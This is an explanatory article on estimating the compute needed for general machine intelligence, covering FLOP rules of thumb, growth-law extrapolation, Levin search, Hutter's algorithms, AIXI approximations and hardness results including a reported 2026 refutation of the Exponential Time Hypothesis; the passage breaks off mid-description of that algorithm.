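# Estimating the compute needed for general machine intelligence from complexity analysis and measured runs

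## What the estimate is and how it is put together

An estimate of the compute needed for general machine intelligence predicts how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to train or run a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual tasks, before anyone has built one. One way to make the estimate is to combine complexity analysis with measured runs. Complexity analysis gives the shape of the curve relating an algorithm's compute to the size of its task, and timed runs on small cases provide the numbers needed to fit the curve. Extending the curve then gives an estimate for a system far too large to test.

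The method has no recognised founding text. People who design algorithms, attack ciphers, build rule-based reasoning programs and train neural networks all use some version of it. In *Algorithms*, Sedgewick and Wayne credit the underlying approach to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who began studying program performance by hypothesis and experiment in the 1970s. Their motivating question is whether a program can handle a large practical input. That question is much harder to answer for general intelligence, mainly because nobody knows how large the input is.

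### Operations, training and running

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as comparing or adding two numbers. Neural networks do almost entirely arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, so the amount of work they do is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it carries out each second.

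A neural network is in effect a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model costs about two FLOP per parameter per token. Training, the process that adjusts the parameters until the predictions improve, costs about three times as much, because after each prediction a "backward pass" works out how every parameter should change, and that takes roughly twice the arithmetic of the prediction itself. These rules of thumb come from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. Put together, they give:

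- running compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token
- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

They are approximations, and some image networks break them by using each parameter many times over.

Epoch AI also works through a real case, the 2017 translation model that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models since. Running the model takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token, and training it takes three times as much per token. Training ran for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, a total of 7.5 billion tokens and about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. One copy of the finished model would have to process more than 22 billion tokens to use as much compute as training did. Training a system and running it often require very different amounts of compute, so a machine that runs a system comfortably may be far too small to train it.

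### Growth laws and what they leave out

Problem size, written n, is the quantity that grows with the task, such as the number of items in a list, rules in a reasoning program, parameters in a network, or tokens in a prompt. Computer scientists use big-O notation to describe how an algorithm's running time depends on n. An algorithm runs in O(n²) time if, for some constant c, its running time never exceeds c × n² once n is large enough. This is an upper bound. A lower bound, written with the Greek letter omega, means that the running time never falls below some positive multiple of the stated function once n is large enough. When the upper and lower bounds use the same function, the bound is tight. One can also prove a lower bound for a problem itself, which then applies to every algorithm that solves it, including those not yet discovered.

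Unless stated otherwise, a bound usually applies to the worst case, the input of a given size that takes the most steps. The average case can take far fewer. Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, needs on the order of n² steps to sort n items in the worst case but only n log n on average. An estimate based on the worst case may therefore greatly overstate the compute needed for ordinary work. An estimate based on the average case requires knowing what ordinary inputs look like, which is difficult for a system meant to do nearly anything.

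Big-O notation also drops the constant factor, the multiplier c. Suppose a fast computer searches a sorted list by reading it from the top, at half a nanosecond per item, while a slow one repeatedly halves the list, at 25,000 nanoseconds per halving. With 1,000 items, the fast computer takes 500 nanoseconds and the slow one takes 250,000. With a million items, they take about the same time. With 16 million, the slow computer is about thirteen times faster. Big-O notation shows which method is faster for large enough lists, but finding the size at which it becomes faster requires timing the programs.

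### The five steps

With those pieces in hand, the estimate goes like this:

1. Decide what "general" is to mean, choose a size variable that stands for it, and set a target value.
2. Take from theory a growth law, that is, a formula for how cost rises with that variable.
3. Carry out and time some sample runs, small enough to finish, and fit the law's constants to them.
4. Project the law to the target size. The target divided by the largest size measured is the extrapolation factor, and the scope for error widens as it grows.
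5. Convert the result into hardware, time or money.

Princeton University's *4.1 Analysis of Algorithms*, a chapter of a programming course, sets out five steps for studying any program's resource use: observe, hypothesise, predict, verify the prediction with further observations, and repeat until hypothesis and observations agree. An estimate of the compute needed for general machine intelligence can follow only the first three. A programmer who predicts that a large sort will take a minute can run it and time it, but nobody can run a general system to check the estimate, because a machine able to do so would make the estimate unnecessary.

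Sample runs can correct the theory within the range they cover. In a standard transformer, every token of a prompt attends to every other, so part of the computation should grow with the square of the prompt's length. In September 2026, Epoch AI timed how long four commercial models took to begin answering as their prompts got longer. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed the expected upward curve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 stayed close to a straight line, and Claude Opus 5's timings were noisier but consistent with one. Epoch AI infers that the two companies have made very different design choices. A few timed runs were enough to show that projecting Claude's compute from the textbook quadratic law would give far too high a figure for very long prompts.

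Converting the estimate into hardware is mostly simple arithmetic, but it has to account for chips running below the peak speed that manufacturers quote. Real programs don't reach that speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, at 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. In its worked example, a model trained for the equivalent of 2,500 days on a single V100, a graphics chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, used about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP if utilisation was 30 percent. The same calculation in reverse converts a projected number of FLOP into chips and days. A wrong guess about utilisation might change the result by a factor of two or so, which is small next to the other uncertainties.

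### An invented example

In a made-up example, a system keeps a memory of n items and has to reorganise all of it whenever something new happens. In theory, the work needed for one update is proportional to n log2 n, where log2 n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. The designers time updates on memories of 1,000 to 100,000 items and find that 15 nanoseconds × n log2 n fits the results well. They have decided that a general system needs a billion items and must finish each update within 50 milliseconds, its real-time limit, to keep up with its surroundings.

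| Items in memory | Time for one update | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 milliseconds | measured |
| 10,000 | 2 milliseconds | measured |
| 100,000 | 25 milliseconds | measured |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 450 seconds | projected |

Dividing 450 seconds by the 50-millisecond limit gives 9,000, so the system needs hardware about 9,000 times faster than the test machine. Alternatively, it needs at least several thousand such machines, which would be enough only if the work splits cleanly among them. The test machine alone could meet the limit with about 190,000 items.

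The extrapolation factor here is 10,000, and the result depends far more on the growth law than on the timings. A 20 percent error in the timings would put the answer between 7,200 and 10,800, which hardly matters. If the cost instead grew with the square of n from the same 25 milliseconds, one update at a billion items would take 29 days. That mistake would tend to show up in the sample runs, where n log n and n² are easy to tell apart.

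The estimate also depends on the designers' choice of one billion items for the memory. They would need a speed-up of about 800 with 100 million items and about 100,000 with 10 billion. They cannot determine from timings of small memories which of these figures applies to general intelligence.

### The weakest step

Researchers have not agreed on a size variable for general intelligence. Choosing one is the weakest step of the estimate, and measuring the sample runs more accurately would not fix it.

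*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) shows how much the estimate depends on the choice. It judges systems by how quickly their failures decline over repeated attempts, and measures size by the number of parameters. It assumes, optimistically by its own account, that this rate keeps improving with size along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For general language tasks, the line reaches the required level at around 10^26 parameters. Just loading such a model into memory would take 5 × 10^15 Nvidia H100 chips. By the two-FLOP rule above, processing a single token would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

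Yet *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions speculation by Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and others that some commercial models have already reached a kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI). On that view, companies have already used the amount of compute required, while the other view puts it beyond any foreseeable machine. Some of the gap may come from assuming a straight-line trend, which could bend. But much of it comes from differences in how each side defines AGI, which calculation can't resolve.

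The disagreement goes beyond loose wording. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) finds that the most familiar definition, "human-level intelligence", has no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed resource budget for comparing performance. An estimate of compute needs all three. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds a 2023 case in which a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

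A usable size variable would have to be countable in small systems, able to keep growing up to the target, and closely related to what people mean by general ability. Parameters and tokens are easy to count, but neither has a known value at which generality begins. Many forecasters have instead taken a target from biology, asking when machines will match the brain's computing capacity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of such forecasts, notes that estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures and how.

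Test scores are closer to what people care about, but they have a ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing yields 25 percent, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025, which is close to the maximum. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 is impossible without cheating. Training compute has no such ceiling, and regulators use it as a stand-in for capability. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for identifying models that may pose "systemic risks". But using training compute as the size variable in this estimate would be circular, because it is the quantity being estimated.

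The most serious recent candidate is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on loss as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". He reports in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's main test set and GPT-4 scored 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The record is long and orderly, but Pachocki also writes that nobody could have been sure beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. Developers' figures are also hard to compare because they test on different data, and nobody knows the lowest loss that is theoretically possible.

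Another difficulty is that this loss describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Pachocki concedes this, and Kaplan (2026) discusses it in his reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but IT之家 gives their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally as 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137. Using loss as the size variable would therefore place GPT-4.5 nearer to general intelligence than o3, even though o3 is more capable.

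## Bounds from algorithms that can solve any well-defined problem

One way around the lack of an agreed size variable is to start with one of the several algorithms that computer scientists have constructed to provably solve every problem in some very broad class. Each has a proven limit on its running time, which depends mainly on the length in bits of a computer program or a proof. That length is easy to count and, unlike a test score, has no ceiling, but using it leads to estimates of more compute than any machine could ever supply.

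### Levin search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a general method for solving problems whose answers are quick to check. In each problem, the task is to take an easily computed function g and a value x and find a y for which g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers, x is their product, and y is the pair of factors.

Levin search runs every possible program on x in parallel and checks whatever comes out. A program l bits long gets a share 2^-l of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the machine and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The search stops at the first output that passes the check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound:

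time ≤ 2^l × (running time of the program + time to check its answer)

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so if a short, fast program exists, the search is short even if nobody knows that program in advance.

Suppose the best program takes a million steps, including the check. If the program is 20 bits long, the bound is about 10^12 steps, which would take an ordinary processor minutes. If it is 100 bits long, or about twelve characters of text, the bound is 1.3 × 10^36 steps, which would take 40 billion years on a machine doing 10^18 steps a second. But program length depends on the programming language, and a language suited to the problem can make a useful program very short. Hutter notes that researchers have solved some rather difficult machine-learning problems with Levin search despite the exponential factor.

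### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search doesn't help when answers are slow to check, and its exponential factor multiplies the whole running time. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter found an algorithm with neither limitation. It starts from a slow program for the problem, or just a formal specification, and looks for a faster program that provably gives the same answers. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as a search through all proofs instead of all programs.

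Three processes share the machine:

1. The first, with 10 percent of the time, goes through every possible proof in order of length. Whenever a proof shows that some program p is correct and never exceeds a stated time limit, the process adds p to a list.
2. The second, also with 10 percent, works out what those time limits come to for the input at hand and keeps track of the lowest.
3. The third, with 80 percent, runs the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes.

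Hutter proves that the total time for an input x satisfies

time ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

where p is any provably correct program, t_p(x) is its provable time limit, and d_p and c_p don't depend on x. The 5 arises because the doubling can waste a factor of four and the third process gets only four fifths of the machine. The restriction to provable programs is necessary. Manuel Blum had shown that some problems have no fastest program at all, only an endless series of faster and faster ones.

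The factor of 5 is small, but c_p is enormous. If the shortest suitable proof is L bits long, c_p is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term of order L². For a 1,000-bit proof, c_p is about 10^309 steps, taking the unstated constant in the L² term to be 1. A thousand bits is only 125 characters, and a full formal proof that a useful program is both correct and fast would be much longer.

The theorem still holds because c_p does not grow with the input. Suppose the known program for some problem takes n³ steps and an undiscovered one takes n². Hutter's algorithm will eventually beat the known program, but only once n³ exceeds 10^309, which happens when n is about 10^103. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down an input that large. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns that O() notation can mislead badly, since 10^42 is O(1) just as 1 is.

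If the algorithm saves its progress through the proofs, c_p applies only once, to the first input. Hutter also suggests replacing the blind listing of proofs with a better theorem prover, which is more realistic now than it was in 2002. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A prover of that kind might find the required proof with a tiny fraction of the work. But no theorem bounds how long it would take, so the smaller compute figure would be unproven.

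A more basic difficulty for general intelligence is that the theorem covers only well-defined problems. Hutter writes that it "does not help at all" with poorly specified ones.

### AIXI and its bounded version

Hutter had already proposed a specification in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that does as well as possible in an unknown world. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. The only assumption about the world is that some computer program could generate it. To choose an action, AIXI does the following:

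1. It considers every program that would have produced the agent's observations and rewards so far, given its actions.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^-l, where l is its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more.
3. It looks m cycles ahead and works out the weighted average reward of every course of action, assuming the best choice at each later cycle.
4. It takes the first action of the best course.

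No computer can run AIXI exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an output. AIXI is optimal in the amount of experience it needs, but its definition ignores computing time. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* illustrates the difference between the two with encrypted messages. The rule for decrypting a message from its public key is short to state, so AIXI would need very little information to learn it, but applying the rule means factoring an enormous number.

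AIXItl is the version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In a setup phase, it goes through every string of L bits and picks out the valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward. It keeps the programs covered by these proofs, except those longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and a prediction of the reward to come, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest prediction. The proofs prevent a bad program's action from being chosen because of an inflated prediction.

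Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any program of at most l bits that runs for at most t steps per cycle. Here, a program does well if it predicts a high reward and a proof of at most L bits shows that it never overestimates its reward. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof. AIXItl takes on the order of 2^l × t steps per cycle, and its setup takes on the order of L² × 2^L steps.

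With l = 300 and t = 10^9, and counting a step as one operation, each cycle takes about 2 × 10^99 operations. At 10^18 operations a second, choosing one action would take 2 × 10^81 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The setup would take far more operations, around 10^307 for proofs of 1,000 bits.

| Longest program allowed | Same amount of text | Operations per cycle, with t = 10^9 |
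|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 characters | 7 × 10^25 |
| 300 bits | about 38 characters | 2 × 10^99 |
| 8,000 bits | 1,000 characters | about 10^2417 |

The compute in the first row is close to 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under in training, and it is enough for only a single action. Faster hardware would barely increase the feasible program length. Genewein and colleagues put growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, which would add two bits a year. Getting from 56 bits to 300 would take some 120 years and a 10^73-fold increase in compute, and physical limits on computing would end that growth long before then.

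Nobody knows which row, if any, applies to general intelligence. A program that learns can be much shorter than a description of everything it ends up knowing, so the program might be a few thousand bits long or many more. The choice of programming language also matters. Translating a program into another language adds only a fixed number of bits, which theorists usually treat as a detail, but in AIXItl 100 extra bits multiply the compute by 10^30.

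Researchers have tried to improve on AIXItl without giving up its generality. AIXI gives two equally short programs the same weight, even if one finishes at once and the other runs for a trillion years. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) instead gives less weight to explanations that take long to compute. This makes the calculation possible in principle, though Genewein and colleagues judge the resulting versions of AIXI still impractical. One of the variants in Susumu Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) uses a programming language in which every program is certain to finish. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) accepts that this method may be stronger than AIXItl but finds the same problem with computation time.

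### What the runnable approximations cost

A version of AIXI that can run has to give up much of its generality. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both of AIXI's compute-intensive parts.

For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the set of all programs with a set of prediction trees, which predict the next bit of experience from at most the D most recent bits. Averaging over these trees one at a time would take on the order of 2^(2^D) steps. Context tree weighting computes the same average in about D steps.

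For planning, they replaced the exhaustive look-ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Exhaustive search is infeasible even in tic-tac-toe, where 9 actions, 19,683 possible observations and 5 possible rewards produce about 3 × 10^53 sequences over nine cycles.

Simulating one future takes on the order of D × m × b steps, where m is the number of cycles ahead and b is the number of bits in an observation and its reward. Learning from a new experience takes on the order of D × b steps. Both step counts grow linearly in each factor and do not depend on how long the agent has been running.

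Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks, using a workstation with two four-core 2.53 GHz processors. The agent started each task without knowing the rules. The table shows what the agent needed to play eight of them optimally or near-optimally.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
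| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker (a three-card deck) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Tiger (choosing between two doors) | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |

The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison Veness and colleagues made. It is impressive that one program learned all these tasks on hardware that many university departments owned. But it needed five million cycles to master a card game played with three cards.

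The ninth task was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which is how a good player scores. Its results kept improving with more experience and more search.

Dividing the measured time per decision by the number of simulated futures and by D × m × b gives a growth-law constant of 100 to 150 nanoseconds in the four heaviest tasks. The constant is higher in the lighter tasks (nearly 1,000 nanoseconds for rock-paper-scissors), perhaps because of fixed overheads.

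Suppose the agent's camera produces a million bits per image, enough for a greyscale picture of about 350 by 350 pixels. Let D be just long enough to cover one image, and let the agent look ten cycles ahead. One simulated future then takes 10^13 steps, or about two weeks at 120 nanoseconds per step. With 500 simulated futures, a single decision would take 19 years. This figure is very rough because it extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion, but no plausible correction would bring it near a real-time limit.

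The amount of experience the agent needs is a bigger obstacle than its speed. Veness and colleagues write that an environment needing a large prediction tree would require "prohibitive amounts of experience", and that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. The mild growth law applies to an agent that is no longer general in the sense that AIXI is.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which avoids exhaustive search by learning to predict the agent's own actions and gradually refining its estimates of their value. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further with AIQI, an agent that directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modelling the world. They prove that AIQI eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour,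 provided its set of possible predictors includes the correct one. The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, so it doesn't yield a compute figure.

Kim and Lee also built a runnable version and compared it with Monte Carlo AIXI. On the 4 × 4 grid, their agent computes 52 probabilities per decision, one for each of 13 levels of reward after each of 4 actions, while Monte Carlo AIXI simulates 40 futures of up to 12 cycles each. This saves computation, but all three tasks in the 2026 comparison (the grid, Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors) come from the 2009 paper. Even on tasks as small as the grid, Kim and Lee stopped Monte Carlo AIXI after 10,000 cycles to keep running time manageable, while their own agent ran for 100,000. The Python code they used probably accounts for part of the slowness.

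### An upper limit, and what it leaves out

Hutter defends the theory because it turns a vague problem into a precise one. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* he argues that it reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions", whereas other general systems rely on assumptions about the environment or have no clear claim to optimality. Genewein and colleagues value AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence, because no agent can earn a higher average reward across all computable worlds when simpler worlds count for more. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building an engine.

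Even the upper limit depends on the weights given to the possible worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights under which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary course of action will bring permanent punishment. Such an agent may never try anything else, and so may never learn to act well.

AIXItl provides a different kind of upper limit on compute. If some program within the limits is generally intelligent and has the required proof, then 2^l × t operations per cycle, plus the setup, are enough to match it. This may be far more than necessary. Establishing a lower limit requires a hardness result, which is a separate kind of theorem.

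The standard objection is that the difficulty lies entirely in the constants. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* argues that simulating just one human's surroundings would make l too large for 2^l to be computable in practice. Hutter largely agrees, writing that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level", and he expects that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would be very difficult. The objection is decisive for compute estimates because the factor 2^l arises from having no idea which programs are worth trying, and practical AI research consists largely of finding out.

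Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large network to predict text may be viewed as approximating AIXI's learning step with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. If that is right, AIXI describes roughly what such training approaches as it scales up. The theory has no formula for how much compute each improvement takes, so researchers have to measure that on real networks.

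## Hardness results and what they imply for a compute budget

People who doubt that general AI is feasible have cited hardness results, which are theorems that no algorithm can solve a given problem with less than a certain amount of work. But nearly all the relevant theorems rest on an unproven assumption, and two of the most widely used assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

### From a hard problem to an impossible budget

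The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three terms. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but finding one by brute force means trying up to 2^n combinations for n variables.

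SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input's length in steps. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for everything in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, a fast procedure that translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem, often 3-SAT, into an instance of the new one. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, remains unproven.

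Many tasks that a general system would face, including planning and scheduling, are NP-hard in their general form. For several reasons, this does not imply that such a system would need an infeasible amount of compute.

NP-hardness describes the worst inputs of each size, which a system may rarely encounter. According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, although some practical instances still take exponential time. Relying on easier inputs is the best-supported way around a hardness result, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

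A system could also compute an approximate answer. If every clause has three different variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. But approximation has limits too, because for some fixed fraction, it is NP-hard to tell a fully satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment leaves at least that fraction of the clauses unsatisfied.

Small problems may be feasible however fast the required compute grows with problem size. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record as an algorithm that takes about 1.307^n steps for n variables. At that rate, 100 variables take about 4 × 10^11 steps, or minutes on an ordinary processor, while 1,000 variables take about 10^116 steps.

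The argument's biggest problem is that humans plan and schedule without solving the worst cases, so a system could match them without solving those cases either. To show that human-level AI needs infeasible compute, one would have to show that human-level behaviour, with its shortcuts and mistakes, would take too much compute to reproduce.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and calls any systems built in the short run "decoys" at best. The theorem concerns the compute needed to find a suitable program from examples, not the compute needed to run it, so it isn't refuted by the fact that the human brain already runs such a program.

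Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the formal problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives pairs, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b, drawn from a distribution D. It must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

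Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s contains those that count as right in situation s, and n is the size of the input. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are right, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time and the program needs to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The learner may also fail most of the time. This is a very low standard, so a proof that no efficient learner can meet it would be a strong result.

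The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one receives samples of n-bit strings, each with a one-bit label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. Work by Shuichi Hirahara (2022) on the NP-hardness of learning programs implies that this is intractable.
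2. Suppose that an efficient learner could solve AI-by-Learning for every distribution D.
3. One could then give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. Success above chance would reveal that a good program exists.
4. This would solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such learner exists.

The crucial assumption, in the second step, is that the learner must succeed for every distribution that an efficient process can sample from, including those that have nothing to do with people.

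Guerzhoy objects that D means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument but an arbitrary distribution in the proof. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail on the artificial distributions that the reduction produces. The proof uses nothing specific to human behaviour, so it would also "show" that a computer can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to separate dark images from bright ones. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn everything learnable in principle, but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

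The paper and van Rooij treat the restriction to efficiently sampleable distributions as significant. Guerzhoy answers that it excludes far too little. It still allows cryptographic hash functions, for example, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them. One possible repair to the proof is that people sometimes carry out complicated algorithms by hand, but they usually write down intermediate steps, which would make learning easier if the data included them. The difficulty might vanish if the training data contained code for the same algorithms.

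A repaired proof would also have to define human behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn images well partly because their design suits images. A theorem about all possible data can't rule out a method that happens to suit human data.

Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they give their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, idealised conditions. Guerzhoy replies that the bound doesn't hold, because they also require her to succeed on every distribution, which may make her task harder than the real one. He is right, so the theorem sets no minimum on training compute. Language models already predict human-written text far better than chance. Success at present sizes can't contradict a theorem about how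 difficulty grows with size, but it gives little support to the idea that human data are as hard to learn as the worst data imaginable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even a valid NP-hardness argument would help little in estimating compute. P ≠ NP implies only that the time needed to solve NP-hard problems outgrows every polynomial, and an estimate needs a specific growth rate. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In the form given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), ETH is the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps times a polynomial in the formula's length. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT, where clauses have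 up to k terms, requires 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so the required time gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as k increases.

The hypotheses looked reasonable because fifty years of work had barely improved on brute force in the worst case (Beame, 2024, *CSE 599I Course Notes*). Progress on 3-SAT had only lowered the base of the exponential. *An Improved Exponential-Time Algorithm for k-SAT* (Paturi, Pudlák and colleagues, 2005) describes an algorithm that first derives new clauses from existing ones, then searches for a solution with a simple randomised procedure. Dominik Scheder's sharper analysis of an algorithm from this line of work gave the record of 1.307^n, or about 2^(0.386n) in the notation of ETH. Other researchers refined the record slightly in 2026.

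A published article claimed to prove the hypothesis that SAT needs exponential time, but Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, rejected the proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

ETH cannot supply a compute figure by itself because it leaves c unspecified. It is consistent with both c = 0.386 and c = 0.01, but a formula with 1,000 variables takes about 10^116 steps at the first value and about a thousand at the second, ignoring the polynomial factor.

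### How the hypothesis fell

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic published another within hours. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, AI models at both companies had found the central results on 16 October, in Anthropic's case without human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but still enough to refute ETH (Root.cz, *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*).

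For every fixed k, the algorithms count all the solutions of a k-SAT formula in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent still increases with n, but more slowly than n itself, so for any c > 0 the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn). That refutes ETH. Because the result holds for every k, it refutes SETH as well.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's method works. For a formula with a moderate number of clauses, it goes roughly like this:

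1. Divide the clauses into clusters. For each cluster, make a table of the ways to set the variables in it.
2. A variable may occur in several clusters, which must agree on its value. Each such agreement is one bit shared between two clusters.
3. The number of solutions is now a sum over all possible values of the shared bits, where each term is a product of table entries. Working it out directly would take exponential time.
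4. Combine the clusters into groups and arrange these in a square grid. Rewrite the agreement conditions as a sum of positive and negative terms, chosen so that merging either whole rows or whole columns makes each term cheaper.
5. The merged rows or columns form a smaller problem of the same type, so the method can be applied again.

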